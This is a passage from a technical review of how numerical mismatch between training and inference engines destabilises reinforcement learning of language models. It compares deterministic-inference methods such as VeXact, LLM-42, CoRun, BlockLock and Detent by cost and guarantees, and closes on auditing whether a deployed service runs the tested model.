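Thinking Machines trained a Qwen2.5-VL model on math problems in three ways, with replies of up to 4,096 tokens. Without any correction for the mismatch, the reward crashed partway through training, and the loss and the KL divergence between the engines spiked around step 318. Training went smoothly with importance weights, which correct for the difference in probabilities, even though the divergence stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes. A persistent mismatch therefore doesn't have to cause a collapse. When both engines produced bitwise identical results, the divergence was exactly zero and training was also smooth.

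Qi and colleagues changed the number format instead. They wanted any failure to reflect the training method rather than impossible problems, so they sampled 40 answers to each problem in a math dataset and kept the 1,460 problems that the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. They used GRPO, a common method that samples several replies to each question and rewards each reply according to how far its score is above the group's average. In BF16, training accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then fell. With FP16 in both engines, training stayed stable and accuracy reached about 99%.

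BF16 training also became unstable after about 150 steps on a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, and collapsed after about 600 steps with LoRA. FP16 training was stable in both cases. Changing both engines to FP16 also makes the trainer's own calculations more precise, so the main comparison can't show that agreement between the engines caused the improvement. But training was also fully stable when Qi and colleagues kept the trainer in BF16 and ran only inference in FP32, although inference took nearly three times as long.

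The 2026 zero-mismatch study removed the gap with a new inference engine, VeXact, which uses the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels, so every log-probability matches the trainer's to the last bit. The first tests used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update from each batch of replies, which rules out mismatch caused by reusing replies after the weights have changed.

Xin and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' BF16 test and also removed the gap. The table compares training rewards in the two studies.

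| Model and method | Ordinary BF16 engines | Identical kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE (VeXact) | 0.574, falling to 0.255 | rose to 0.753 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO (VeXact) | 0.87, falling to almost 0 | stayed near 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO (Xin and colleagues) | 0.733, falling to 0.436 | rose to 0.843 |

The models also got worse at problems outside the training set. In the first row, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM but reached 0.534 with VeXact. In the third row, AIME accuracy fell from 29.2% to 8.5% with ordinary engines. VeXact was also more stable than vLLM with two other random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model.

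The GRPO runs also show how a standard safeguard can miss the mismatch between the engines. GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its old value, which the trainer can either recalculate or take from vLLM's records. If the trainer recalculates it, the ratio of new to old probability starts at exactly 1 no matter what probability vLLM gave the token, so the limit can't detect the mismatch. The run in the table used recalculated values. Its reward had already fallen to about 0.40 by step 650, while the usual measure of how far each update moved the model looked normal. With vLLM's recorded values, the reward also fell to about 0.4 but didn't reach zero.

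### Small changes with large effects

Ke and colleagues found that aligning only part of the calculation can be enough to keep training stable. They first compared compiled execution, which fuses operations, with eager execution, which runs them separately. Training was stable when both engines used the same mode, and it collapsed in both mixed combinations. By default, vLLM compiles and the Hugging Face trainer doesn't, so the default settings produce one of the combinations that collapsed.

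They then kept vLLM unchanged and made the trainer round at the same points as vLLM in the parts affected by compilation. This prevented collapse in all four Qwen-family models they trained. Aligning only RoPE was also enough, even though it reduced the starting KL divergence for Qwen3-1.7B by only 3.4%.

The average gap is therefore a poor predictor of whether training will fail. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in different parts of the network affect the updates differently. Removing a small error that always pushes the weights in the same direction could matter more than removing a larger one that averages out. They didn't measure the updates to check this, and both of their datasets were mathematical.

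Li, Zhou and Lan studied how the gap changes during training. They divided it into two parts:

δ = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

Here p_old is the trainer's probability with the weights the inference engine used, and p_new is its probability with the current weights. The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from out-of-date weights, and the second is the numerical discrepancy. Many large training systems have some lag because they keep generating replies while the trainer updates the model.

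The experiments used models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained for 40 steps on an arithmetic game. With an FP8 inference engine, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout. With a BF16 engine that kept its original weights, the discrepancy caused by outdated weights grew about a hundredfold as the trainer's weights changed. The numerical discrepancy lowered accuracy even though it stayed steady. The smaller model reached 46.5% accuracy with a BF16 engine and up-to-date weights, but only 26.4% with the FP8 engine and no correction. Subtracting the numerical discrepancy brought accuracy back to 46.5%.

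In longer runs, however, Qi and colleagues saw the numerical mismatch grow before every collapse, even though both engines had the same weights. Ke and colleagues also saw it rise as their baseline runs failed. The 40-step runs probably ended before this stage, and they used an ordinary BF16 engine as the standard of correct training, so they can't show whether BF16 mismatch does harm over hundreds of steps. The mismatch may grow later in a run because a deteriorating model chooses more unlikely tokens, for which the possible gap is larger. In that case, the growing mismatch would be partly a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

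### Does rounding cause the collapse?

The zero-mismatch study concludes that mismatch alone can cause a collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch depends on how training proceeds and that smaller updates suppress it, contrary to the usual view that it is a fixed numerical defect. Ke and colleagues describe the method as lowering the learning rate when the length of the replies signals approaching instability.

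These findings are compatible. If a run fails only when a numerical gap and large updates occur together, removing either one will prevent the failure. Researchers will then attribute the failure to rounding if they change only the engine, and to the updates if they change only the learning rate.

The VeXact comparison can't separate rounding from software faults as causes of the mismatch. Replacing vLLM with VeXact removes differences in rounding, but also any bug in vLLM's version of the model or in how vLLM reports probabilities. Li, Zhou and Lan list several non-numerical causes of disagreement. For example, the inference engine may report probabilities that don't match the distribution it sampled from, or the trainer may convert the reply to text and back into slightly different tokens.

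The experiments that keep vLLM are better evidence that rounding caused the collapse, because the changes that stopped it would not have fixed a token-conversion bug. Ke and colleagues changed only where the trainer rounded, and Qi and colleagues changed only the precision of inference.

Even so, some reported gaps look too large for ordinary rounding. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes replies in which a single token had a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and about 0.01 in the trainer, while the probabilities of the other tokens differed by about 0.001. Such tokens often triggered a collapse. Several corrections only delayed it by a few steps, but strict filtering of the affected replies prevented it. Early in Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, the probabilities of some tokens differed by 0.9 or more, which requires a change of at least 5.9 in log-odds. In the BF16 tests on a smaller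 model described earlier, 99.9% of logit margins changed by at most 0.375.

Expert routing could explain some extreme gaps. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that logit differences in a dense model stayed small, as expected from BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a few were very large. Large differences became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers. Routing can't explain Qi and colleagues' case, because their 1.5-billion-parameter model is dense. Either the network sometimes amplifies rounding enormously or one of the engines had a fault. Comparing the two engines layer by layer on a few of those tokens would probably show which.

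Rounding differences between engines can therefore cause a collapse under common training settings, but all three models that Yu and colleagues trained without any correction ended up better than they started.

### Comparing the remedies

Importance weights correct for the gap without removing it. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution by p/q. In the example with tokens A and B, the weights are 0.50/0.51 and 0.50/0.49, which restores the balance exactly. The LongCat-Next token would get a weight of about 0.025. The opposite case is dangerous because a token with q = 0.01 and p = 0.4 would get a weight of 40. Trainers therefore usually cap the weight at a value such as 2 or 3, or discard tokens with extreme weights, though either choice brings back some bias.

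Weighting each token separately still leaves an error, because the earlier part of the reply also came from the other engine. Weighting the whole reply by the product of its tokens' ratios corrects this, but a few replies can dominate the update. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 test, token weights only delayed the collapse, and accuracy peaked at 82% in one framework and 88% in the other. Weighting whole replies and discarding those with extreme weights kept training stable but slow, and accuracy reached 95%. In the zero-mismatch study, capping token weights and also rejecting replies with a large total mismatch came close to VeXact's results. Choosing these limits is easier with an exact reference, which most developers don't have.

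FP16 makes the gap itself smaller. Qi and colleagues measured a mismatch over whole replies about 24 times smaller than in BF16, and the differences between training methods almost disappeared. FP16's disadvantage is its limited range. Trainers handle very small gradients by scaling them up before the calculation and back down afterward, but activations in very large models may overflow.

In Ma and colleagues' version of routing replay, the inference engine records which experts processed each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still calculates the experts' relative weights from its own router scores, so the router continues to learn. In the training system described in *Miles v0.1* (2026), the record takes one 32-bit number per token, layer and chosen expert. With 48 layers and eight experts per token, that is about 15 megabytes for a 10,000-token reply. The *ZAYA1-8B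 Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change for stable training that is specific to mixture-of-experts models.

Replay can't remove ordinary rounding differences, and it does nothing for dense models. It can also introduce a bias, which *Router Drift Control* analyzes. If the current router would choose experts 2 and 5 but the record contains 2 and 7, expert 5 gets no update from that token, and the trainer optimizes a combination the router would no longer choose.

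Yu and colleagues compared several remedies on mixture-of-experts models. They trained each model on GSM8K with three random seeds per method and averaged its accuracy over five math benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
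| Token weights with a fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Discarding tokens with extreme weights | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The last method, which is their own, limits the weight to 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The limit is about 1.02 for a token with a probability of 99% and 3.1 for one with a probability of 10%, so it is tighter for likely tokens, on which the engines should nearly agree, than for unlikely ones, where larger gaps are normal. Of the values they tried on the first model, 2.3 did best on the same benchmarks, so that model's score may be slightly too high. For the two stronger models, the scores of the trained versions differ by less than two points.

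FP16 helped much less here than in Qi and colleagues' tests, which included a version of the same 30-billion-parameter model. The uncorrected runs ended above their starting scores, so there was less damage to prevent. Finer rounding also doesn't guarantee that both engines choose the same experts.

Of these remedies, only identical kernels bring the gap to exactly zero, provided the inference engine also has up-to-date weights. They run slower or take engineering work, and they have to cover every operation in both engines. For a developer who can't replace an engine, making the two programs round at the same points is a promising and much smaller change, but so far the evidence comes only from Qwen-family models.

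### What carries over to deployment

Training improves the model as the training engine runs it, but users get the model as an inference engine runs it. Qi and colleagues argue that the best weights for one may not be the best for the other, which they call the deployment gap. Suppose one set of weights scores 80% in the training engine and 77% in the inference engine, while another scores 79% in both. Training would select the first set, but users would be better off with the second. Importance weights don't solve this, because they make the update correct for the training engine. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) treats the inference engine's version of the model as the real objective. According to Ke and colleagues, its method accepts or rejects an update based on an estimate of the discrepancy on the inference side.

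The logic is sound, but the evidence on the size of the deployment gap is indirect. Qi and colleagues point out that their best corrected BF16 run reached 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for FP16. That run also learned more slowly because of its noisy weights, which could explain the difference. A direct test would run one trained model in both engines and compare the scores. When only the inference format changed, the model they started from scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32, with 32 answers per question. Differences of that size could easily be chance.

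The zero-mismatch study found another sign that some improvements don't transfer. In the first ten steps of a run with vLLM, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their rewards. With VeXact, none did. But a single update changes most probabilities so little that rounding can reverse the apparent direction, and many small changes can still add up to a change in the intended direction. Rewards in several of the mismatched runs rose for hundreds of steps before they fell.

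The collapse doesn't happen in ordinary use. In training, each biased update changes the weights that produce the next replies, so small errors can build up over hundreds of steps. A deployed model's weights stay fixed. Rounding can change one reply, but the next request starts from the same weights. A mismatch that ruins a training run may therefore have little effect on the average quality of a deployed model's replies.

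Measurements of the gap are still useful after training, because developers who recorded both engines' probabilities already have millions of comparisons for nearly final weights. The largest gaps deserve as much attention as the average, since they can reveal routing changes or software faults that don't show in the average. If the production service uses a different engine, number format or GPU, the developers need to repeat the comparison, because the records cover only the two engines used in training.

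## Making the paths agree: methods, costs and limits

Identical kernels kept reinforcement learning stable, but other methods can also make serving paths agree. These methods also help identify why the paths differ. If a method changes only one suspected cause and the differences vanish, that cause was probably responsible.

### Finer rounding

The simplest method is to calculate in FP32. The order of addition can still change, but this affects the results much less. In the tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B described earlier, changing the batch moved logit margins nearly 7,000 times less in FP32 than in BF16.

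Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 doubles both memory use and inference time compared with BF16. Their LayerCast method uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the weights of the linear layers in BF16 and converting each one to FP32 just before multiplying. The conversion is exact, and all the arithmetic runs in FP32. The memory saving is less than half, presumably because the KV cache and other intermediate numbers still take 32 bits.

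With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to MATH500 problems diverged between settings, compared with 2.2% in full FP32 and over 90% in BF16. This is good evidence that rounding caused most of the differences, since an error such as a wrong attention mask would cause as much divergence in FP32 as in BF16. But some solutions still diverged, so FP32 can't guarantee a repeatable reply. Its advantage is that it helps across a wider range of settings, which here included two types of GPU. None of the methods below guarantees the same bits on a different type of GPU.

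### One order of addition for every batch

Thinking Machines kept the order of addition constant without changing the number format. For matrix multiplication, its engineers compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every shape, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. For attention, they split the computation into pieces of a fixed size, as described earlier.

They timed standard vLLM and the batch-invariant version on a one-GPU server generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens with Qwen3-8B. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 after they improved the attention kernel, and they had made no serious effort to optimize the rest. Batch invariance also worked as a causal test, both on the replies about Richard Feynman and, with similar kernels, in Kadadekar's refusal test.

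SGLang and vLLM, the two major open-source engines, now have deterministic modes based on this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's mode, compared with 61.5% for the first demonstration (the 42-second run). Later measurements vary much more. They include tests of vLLM's mode in *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method.

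| Measured by | Engine | Cost compared with standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | throughput 24% to 36% lower when all requests are available at the start |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency per token |
| Qi, Reviriego and colleagues | vLLM | 2.2 to 2.5 times the latency |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM | throughput up to 74% lower |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency per token |

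Load explains part of this range. If requests arrive faster than a slowed server can answer them, they queue and waiting times keep growing. Xin and colleagues note that the worst cases for both engines came from runs like this. In the two cases they describe where each system ran at 67% to 100% of its own maximum throughput, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as the researchers' method.

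The engines have also improved. On one GPU with Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode more than doubled the median latency at 12 requests per second, from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. On a newer version of SGLang and a faster variant of the same GPU, Xin and colleagues measured an increase of 39% to 49% at similar loads. They also found that the mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the newer version as in the older one, so estimates of the slowdown from 2025 are probably too high for current software.

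Most of the slowdown comes from matrix multiplication. For one of the matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues measured 527 trillion operations per second with NVIDIA's library and 194 trillion with the batch-invariant kernel. That 63% loss is much larger than the 20% in the first demonstration. The batch-invariant kernel can't split sums to occupy idle cores, and it didn't use some of the newer hardware's features.

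### What the deterministic modes support

vLLM's deterministic mode now runs on older NVIDIA GPUs such as the A100 and on some AMD and Intel hardware, although an earlier version of the documentation listed an H100-class GPU or newer as a requirement. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including mixture-of-experts models as large as DeepSeek-V3. It works with tensor parallelism only if the tensors that the GPUs add together have a size that is a multiple of 16 bytes. Otherwise, the engine may switch algorithms when the batch size changes.

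SGLang's deterministic mode works with chunked prefill and random sampling. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, it can reuse cached prompt prefixes with most attention kernels but not with FlashInfer, one of two possible defaults on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Operators using those GPUs may have to choose another kernel to keep prefix caching.

It is less clear whether vLLM's batch-invariant mode supports prefix caching. *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, vLLM's list of planned work, includes both prefix caching and speculative decoding. But Xin and colleagues ran the mode with prefix caching on, and it passed all their tests, so the list may be out of date.

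A deterministic mode may not work on every server. In December 2025, Yang, In and Zhang tested the first version of vLLM's batch-invariant mode and reported in *Batch-invariance* that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant on their machines. They didn't test the larger model that vLLM's developers had used. *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp* describes a vLLM test that compares ordinary decoding with speculative decoding, which checks four tokens per pass. With batch invariance on, the two outputs should match, but the test sometimes failed on L4 GPUs.

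SGLang's mode can also fail when requests in a batch use different kinds of sampling. Xin and colleagues found that replies generated by random sampling with a fixed seed were repeatable if every request in the batch used the same kind of sampling, but changed in all 20 tests in which another request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling (which excludes the least likely tokens). A server with varied users would often have such mixtures, so an operator should test the mode with realistic traffic.

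### Generating quickly and checking by replay

If one request in a batch needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch has to use the slower batch-invariant kernels. In tests by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic.

Their alternative, LLM-42, reached 911. It generates tokens with the standard kernels and then checks only the requests that need to be repeatable. In an example where it checks four positions at a time, prefill has produced a reliable first token, T, and ordinary decoding has added A, B and C. The engine runs all four tokens through the model again in one pass, which gives a prediction after each.

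- If the predictions are A, B, C and D, the engine accepts A, B and C. It also accepts D, which the checking pass computed from text it has just confirmed.
- If the predictions start with A and X, the engine accepts A and X, discards B and C, and resumes decoding from X.

Every check adds at least one token, and the user sees only accepted tokens. The engine also replaces the keys and values from ordinary decoding with those from the checking pass, because small differences in the cache could otherwise change later tokens.

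The check is repeatable because it always processes the same number of tokens, and most matrix-multiplication kernels are position-invariant (at a fixed batch size, a row's place in the batch doesn't affect its result). Prefill is repeatable because LLM-42 doesn't mix a prompt with arbitrary other requests.

Checking more tokens at a time uses the GPU more efficiently but wastes more work when a token fails the check. In one test, the engine had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues get most of the benefit of both long and short checks by checking 32 tokens from each of eight requests in the same pass.

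Their results suggest that failures add little overhead, but other measurements are less favorable. When the engine checked 64 tokens at a time, Zhao and colleagues found that it discarded 18% of generated tokens for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, so rounding may have sent some tokens to different experts. When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels in their test. LLM-42 therefore suits a service where only a small share of requests need repeatable replies.

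LLM-42 doesn't make prefill and decoding agree, so it can't reuse a cached conversation in the next turn. If it did, a reply's keys and values would depend on whether the server still had them cached or had to recompute them by prefill. An activation monitor would have to read activations from the checking pass, because those from ordinary decoding still vary with the batch. This would delay the monitor slightly, but it could still act before the user saw the text.

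### Keeping the shape of the batch fixed

If standard kernels are position-invariant, an engine can avoid most differences by always giving them batches of the same shape. CoRun, the method of Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone during prefill. During decoding, it always runs 256 rows and fills empty ones with dummy tokens. It also turns off split-KV during decoding and fixes the order in which GPUs combine their results, because these operations can depend on more than the number of rows.

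CoRun raised throughput by 15% to 324% over vLLM's deterministic mode on three large models. The gain is smallest when traffic is light. With a single active request, CoRun becomes slower than the deterministic mode once it pads the batch beyond 64 rows. Processing prompts one at a time also makes users wait. In one test, when 256 requests arrived at once, the engine generated no replies for 30 seconds while it processed the prompts. That delay would matter for a chat service, but may not for a benchmark or a training run.

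Zhao and colleagues tested whether CoRun is deterministic by running 32 prompts per model, first alone and then together. All the tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly. Each reply had at most eight tokens, so the test would have missed any fault that appears only in longer replies.

*BlockLock* instead keeps several prompts in the same prefill pass and fixes the batch width. With 64-token blocks, a 150-token prompt needs three blocks, so it goes into a batch whose rows are all 192 tokens wide. Ordinary padding would make the rows only as wide as the longest prompt, which might be 160 tokens in one batch and 190 in the next. A second version puts all the prompts in one long row, with the protected request at the end and filler tokens to keep its position fixed. It then continues only that request.

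Qi, Reviriego and colleagues ran each request ten times, changing the other requests in the batch but keeping the batch size the same. With ordinary padding, 52.6% of pairs of replies had identical tokens. Both versions of BlockLock gave identical tokens every time, and the scores of the top 20 candidates matched to the last bit. In batches of four, the first version took 5% to 7% longer than standard vLLM on average.

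These timings cover fixed groups of requests of similar length. They leave out the delay on a real server from waiting for such groups to form or filling the gaps with padding. BlockLock was also 3.1 to 3.3 times as fast as a CoRun-style baseline in batches of four, but CoRun performs badly when so few of its rows are in use. With prompts padded to 4,096 tokens, the baseline was slightly faster than BlockLock.

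The same experiments found an exception to the rule that inference kernels give identical results when rerun on the same input. On an H100, one of NVIDIA's attention kernels gave different results for the same prompt, even with no other requests in the batch. Four runs under the CoRun-style baseline produced two different texts. At the 280th decoding step, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, one BF16 step, and the top two candidate tokens swapped places. The variation disappeared when the researchers turned off that kernel. They didn't establish whether unpredictable thread order caused it, but keeping the batch the same can't prevent differences that arise when a kernel is rerun on identical input.

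### Fixing the choice of kernel

Detent, the method of Xin and colleagues, lets the shape of the batch vary but holds constant the few numbers through which the shape affects the engine's choice of kernel. A busy server therefore uses the same settings as a quiet one.

A solver first finds the smallest set of numbers that must stay constant. For Llama-3.1-70B, three numbers are enough for attention and another three for adding results across GPUs. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs three more for its mixture-of-experts layers. The solver then works out which values are valid for these numbers, and a tuning program times some of them on sample traffic. For the Qwen model, tuning each kind of kernel separately reduces 1.6 million combinations to 3,020 candidates, of which the program measured 76. Tuning took 10 to 20 minutes for each workload.

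The constants guarantee identical results only if the kernels are batch-invariant. Xin and colleagues therefore replaced several standard kernels, including the one for matrix multiplication, and changed FlashAttention-3 to use pieces of a fixed size. On four H100s, Detent's latency per token, averaged over the loads in each workload, was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes.

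Xin and colleagues also used Detent to test whether prefill and decoding can agree. They generated 512 replies by decoding with each of three models, then ran the finished texts through the same model as prefill. Every log-probability matched to the last bit, and the replies could be regenerated exactly with other batches and cache splits. The differences between prefill and decoding therefore disappeared when the order of addition no longer depended on how the engine had divided the text.

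CoRun and BlockLock mostly keep the standard kernels and hold the batch shape constant, while Detent allows any shape and keeps the choice of kernel fixed. Both approaches eliminate the differences, which strongly suggests that batch shape changes a reply by changing how kernels add numbers, and that the content of other requests and the timing of GPU threads have little effect.

Detent's speed depends on how well the tuning matches the traffic. When Xin and colleagues ran the Qwen model on long documents with constants tuned for short chats, it took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right constants. Retuning solves this but can change the output, because the new constants may change the order of addition. An operator who wants to reproduce an old reply has to save the constants along with the weights and the software version.

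None of these scheduling and kernel methods helps if a request's result depends mathematically on other requests, as it does with FP8 scales shared across a batch or limits on the number of tokens per expert.

### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same result on two GPUs as on four. In some layers, tensor parallelism gives each GPU a share of the outputs, and each GPU computes its sums in full, so the order stays the same. In others, it gives each GPU part of every sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* makes these layers agree by adding in the order of a fixed binary tree. With four partial sums, the orders compare as follows:

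| Number of GPUs | Usual order | Tree order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ((a + b) + c) + d | (a + b) + (c + d) |
| 2 | (a + b) + (c + d) | (a + b) + (c + d) |
| 4 | depends on how the GPUs combine their results | (a + b) + (c + d) |

With two GPUs, each computes one half of the tree, and the last addition combines the two results. With four GPUs, each holds one partial sum, and both levels of addition take place between GPUs. The developers wrote new kernels for matrix multiplication and for adding results across GPUs, and combined them with batch-invariant kernels for everything else. Outputs were then bit-for-bit identical in tests on one, two, four and eight GPUs. Counts that aren't powers of two wouldn't fit the tree as described.

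This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the two engines often use different numbers of GPUs. It could also help a developer who tests a model on one GPU and serves it on eight. Other ways of using several GPUs cause less trouble. Giving each GPU a full copy of the model only changes the batch size, and putting different layers on different GPUs doesn't split any sum across GPUs.

### Comparing the methods

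In the table, "same" means the method guarantees identical bits when that condition changes, "close" means small differences remain but rarely change the text, and "no" means the guarantee doesn't cover that condition.

| Method | Other requests | Cache splits | GPU count | GPU type | Software version | Reported cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | close | close | close | close | no | twice the time and memory of BF16 | 7 to 8 billion parameters, 12 settings |
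| LayerCast | close | close | close | close | no | 34% less memory than FP32 | as for FP32 |
| vLLM's mode | same | same | no | no | no | 2.2 to 10.3 times the latency | 8 to 70 billion parameters, one to four GPUs |
| SGLang's mode | same, except with mixed sampling | same, with most attention kernels | no | no | no | 34% slower on average; up to 6.34 times the latency | 8 to 70 billion parameters, one to four GPUs |
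| LLM-42 | same, for chosen requests | no | no | no | no | 2% less throughput if one request in 11 is repeatable | Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 |
| CoRun | same | no | no | no | no | 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's mode | three large models, up to 256 requests at once |
| BlockLock | same, at a fixed batch size | no | no | no | no | 5% to 7% more latency | speed tests on 8 and 14 billion parameters, batches of four |
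| Detent | same | same | no | no | no | 4% to 17% more latency per token | 30 and 70 billion parameters, four H100s |
| Tree-based kernels | same, with batch-invariant kernels | as in those kernels | same | no | no | new kernels to write and maintain | 7 to 32 billion parameters, one to eight GPUs |

The overhead figures for every method except the two deterministic modes come from the method's own developers, who chose the workloads. Measurements of the same deterministic mode differ several-fold, so a gap of a few percentage points between Detent and BlockLock does not show which has less overhead. An operator choosing between them would have to test both on their own traffic.

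The guarantees are easier to compare. The column on cache splits matters most to someone who wants a probe to give the same score on live text as on a saved transcript, because decoding a text and then rereading it changes the cache split in an extreme way. LLM-42, CoRun and BlockLock can repeat a reply exactly and still leave the probe with different scores on the live text and the transcript.

### Is it worth the cost?

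There is little public evidence that developers use these methods when serving ordinary users. Zhao and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 uses deterministic execution for debugging, stability analysis and reproducible post-training, but these are all part of development. Gond and colleagues suggest that the slowdown may be why such modes have mostly been used for debugging and verification. Their paper dates from January 2026, before Detent and BlockLock reduced the reported overhead, so adoption could change.

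Deterministic inference is most worth its overhead when engineers compare two versions of a system. In the load tests described earlier, a change in server load alone altered 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 1,319 answers. A software bug that changed ten answers would be hard to find among them. With a deterministic engine, any changed answer must come from the new version, although the cause could be a harmless kernel update rather than a bug. Determinism also helps engineers investigate incidents, because they can regenerate the exact reply that a user received.

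Making the paths agree also matters for agents that use tools, because a changed function call might delete the wrong file, whereas a changed word in a chat is usually harmless. When Qi, Reviriego and colleagues changed the shape of the batch, two of 188 function-calling requests produced a different call.

For someone who only wants to know how good a model is, more samples are probably a better use of GPU time than bitwise reproducibility. If a reproducible mode makes an evaluation 35% slower, the extra GPU time could instead produce about 35% more samples, which would reduce the sampling error by about 14%. Bitwise reproducibility doesn't reduce that error.

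Gond and colleagues also object that determinism can harm creative work, where users benefit from variety. This is a good argument against greedy decoding or a fixed random seed, but a weak one against deterministic kernels. In SGLang's deterministic mode, different seeds still give different replies, and each reply can be reproduced from its seed. However, the mode uses seed 42 for every request unless the caller chooses another, so an operator could remove the variety by accident.

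### Identical results can be identically wrong

Fixing the order of addition makes a sum repeatable but doesn't make it more accurate. In the BF16 example from the first section, a kernel that always starts from 1.0 always returns 1.0. The true sum is 1.0043, and the other order gives a closer result, 1.0078.

Benchmark scores behave the same way. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the GSM8K problems with two sets of Detent's constants. Every answer was repeatable under each set, but the model scored 93.48% with one and 94.16% with the other, a difference of nine problems. SGLang's deterministic mode gave a third repeatable score, 93.63%. With the standard engine, varying the load changed the score by only four problems. These differences are well within the statistical uncertainty of about 1.3 points, so they don't show that any configuration makes the model better at mathematics.

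A repeatable score also applies only to the configuration that produced it. If a developer evaluates a model in deterministic mode and then serves it with standard kernels, other researchers can reproduce the score exactly, but users' replies are computed differently from the ones evaluated. The developer would have to use the same mode for both. Serving in deterministic mode was hard to justify when it doubled the cost, but Detent adds 4% to 17%, which may be affordable for services where individual replies matter.

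## Checking deployed services: is the model in use the model that was tested?

People who rely on a test result usually can't see which configuration a service runs, because the provider controls the weights, the prompt template, the number formats and the kernels. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider could save money by quietly serving a smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one it advertises. An honest provider can also change a model's behavior through a bug. Auditors want to detect both without accusing providers whose servers merely round differently from the auditors' own.

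### Four meanings of "the same model"

Two services can run the same model in one sense and different models in another.

| Meaning | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Same weights | prompt template, sampling rule, number formats, bugs |
| Same function in exact arithmetic | rounding |
| Same output distribution within a stated tolerance | anything with a small enough effect, including the weights |
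| Same bits | nothing in the outputs compared |

Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting the next. A service with the right weights but the wrong prompt template computes a different function of the user's text. A service with an 8-bit KV cache would compute the same function in exact arithmetic, where the cache isn't rounded, but in practice the rounding may noticeably change its output distribution. A quantized model has different weights, yet its replies may be close enough to the original's for many purposes.

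Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, turn the third meaning into a formal requirement. For every request x in an agreed set,

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

Here M(x) is the distribution of replies from the model the customer ordered, S(x) is the distribution of replies from the service, and D measures the distance between them. The tolerance ε allows for harmless numerical differences from batching, hardware and kernels. The customer and provider would have to agree on both D and ε for the requirement to mean much.

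For an evaluation report that gives average scores, the deployed model needs to have the same output distribution as the tested model, within a tolerance well below the score differences the report discusses. The outputs need to be bit-for-bit identical only if readers are meant to reproduce individual answers.

A safety claim needs a much tighter tolerance because it often concerns rare events. Suppose D is the largest difference in the probability of any event, and the tolerance ε is 0.01. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts during testing, the deployed version could do so 101 times in 10,000 and still meet the requirement. Rounding is very unlikely to cause such an increase, but the tolerance doesn't rule it out. A claim that depends on an activation monitor also needs evidence about the activations, which the output distribution doesn't provide.

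An auditor wants to know whether the provider ran the agreed weights and procedure, but usually sees only outputs and has to infer the answer from them. Bit-exact serving would let the auditor rerun the agreed model and check whether the outputs match exactly, but only with the same hardware and software.

### Replaying a reply with the same random numbers

At a nonzero temperature, a service running the tested model gives different replies to the same question, so one unexpected reply doesn't prove that the model has changed. *DiFR* removes most of this variation by fixing the random seed.

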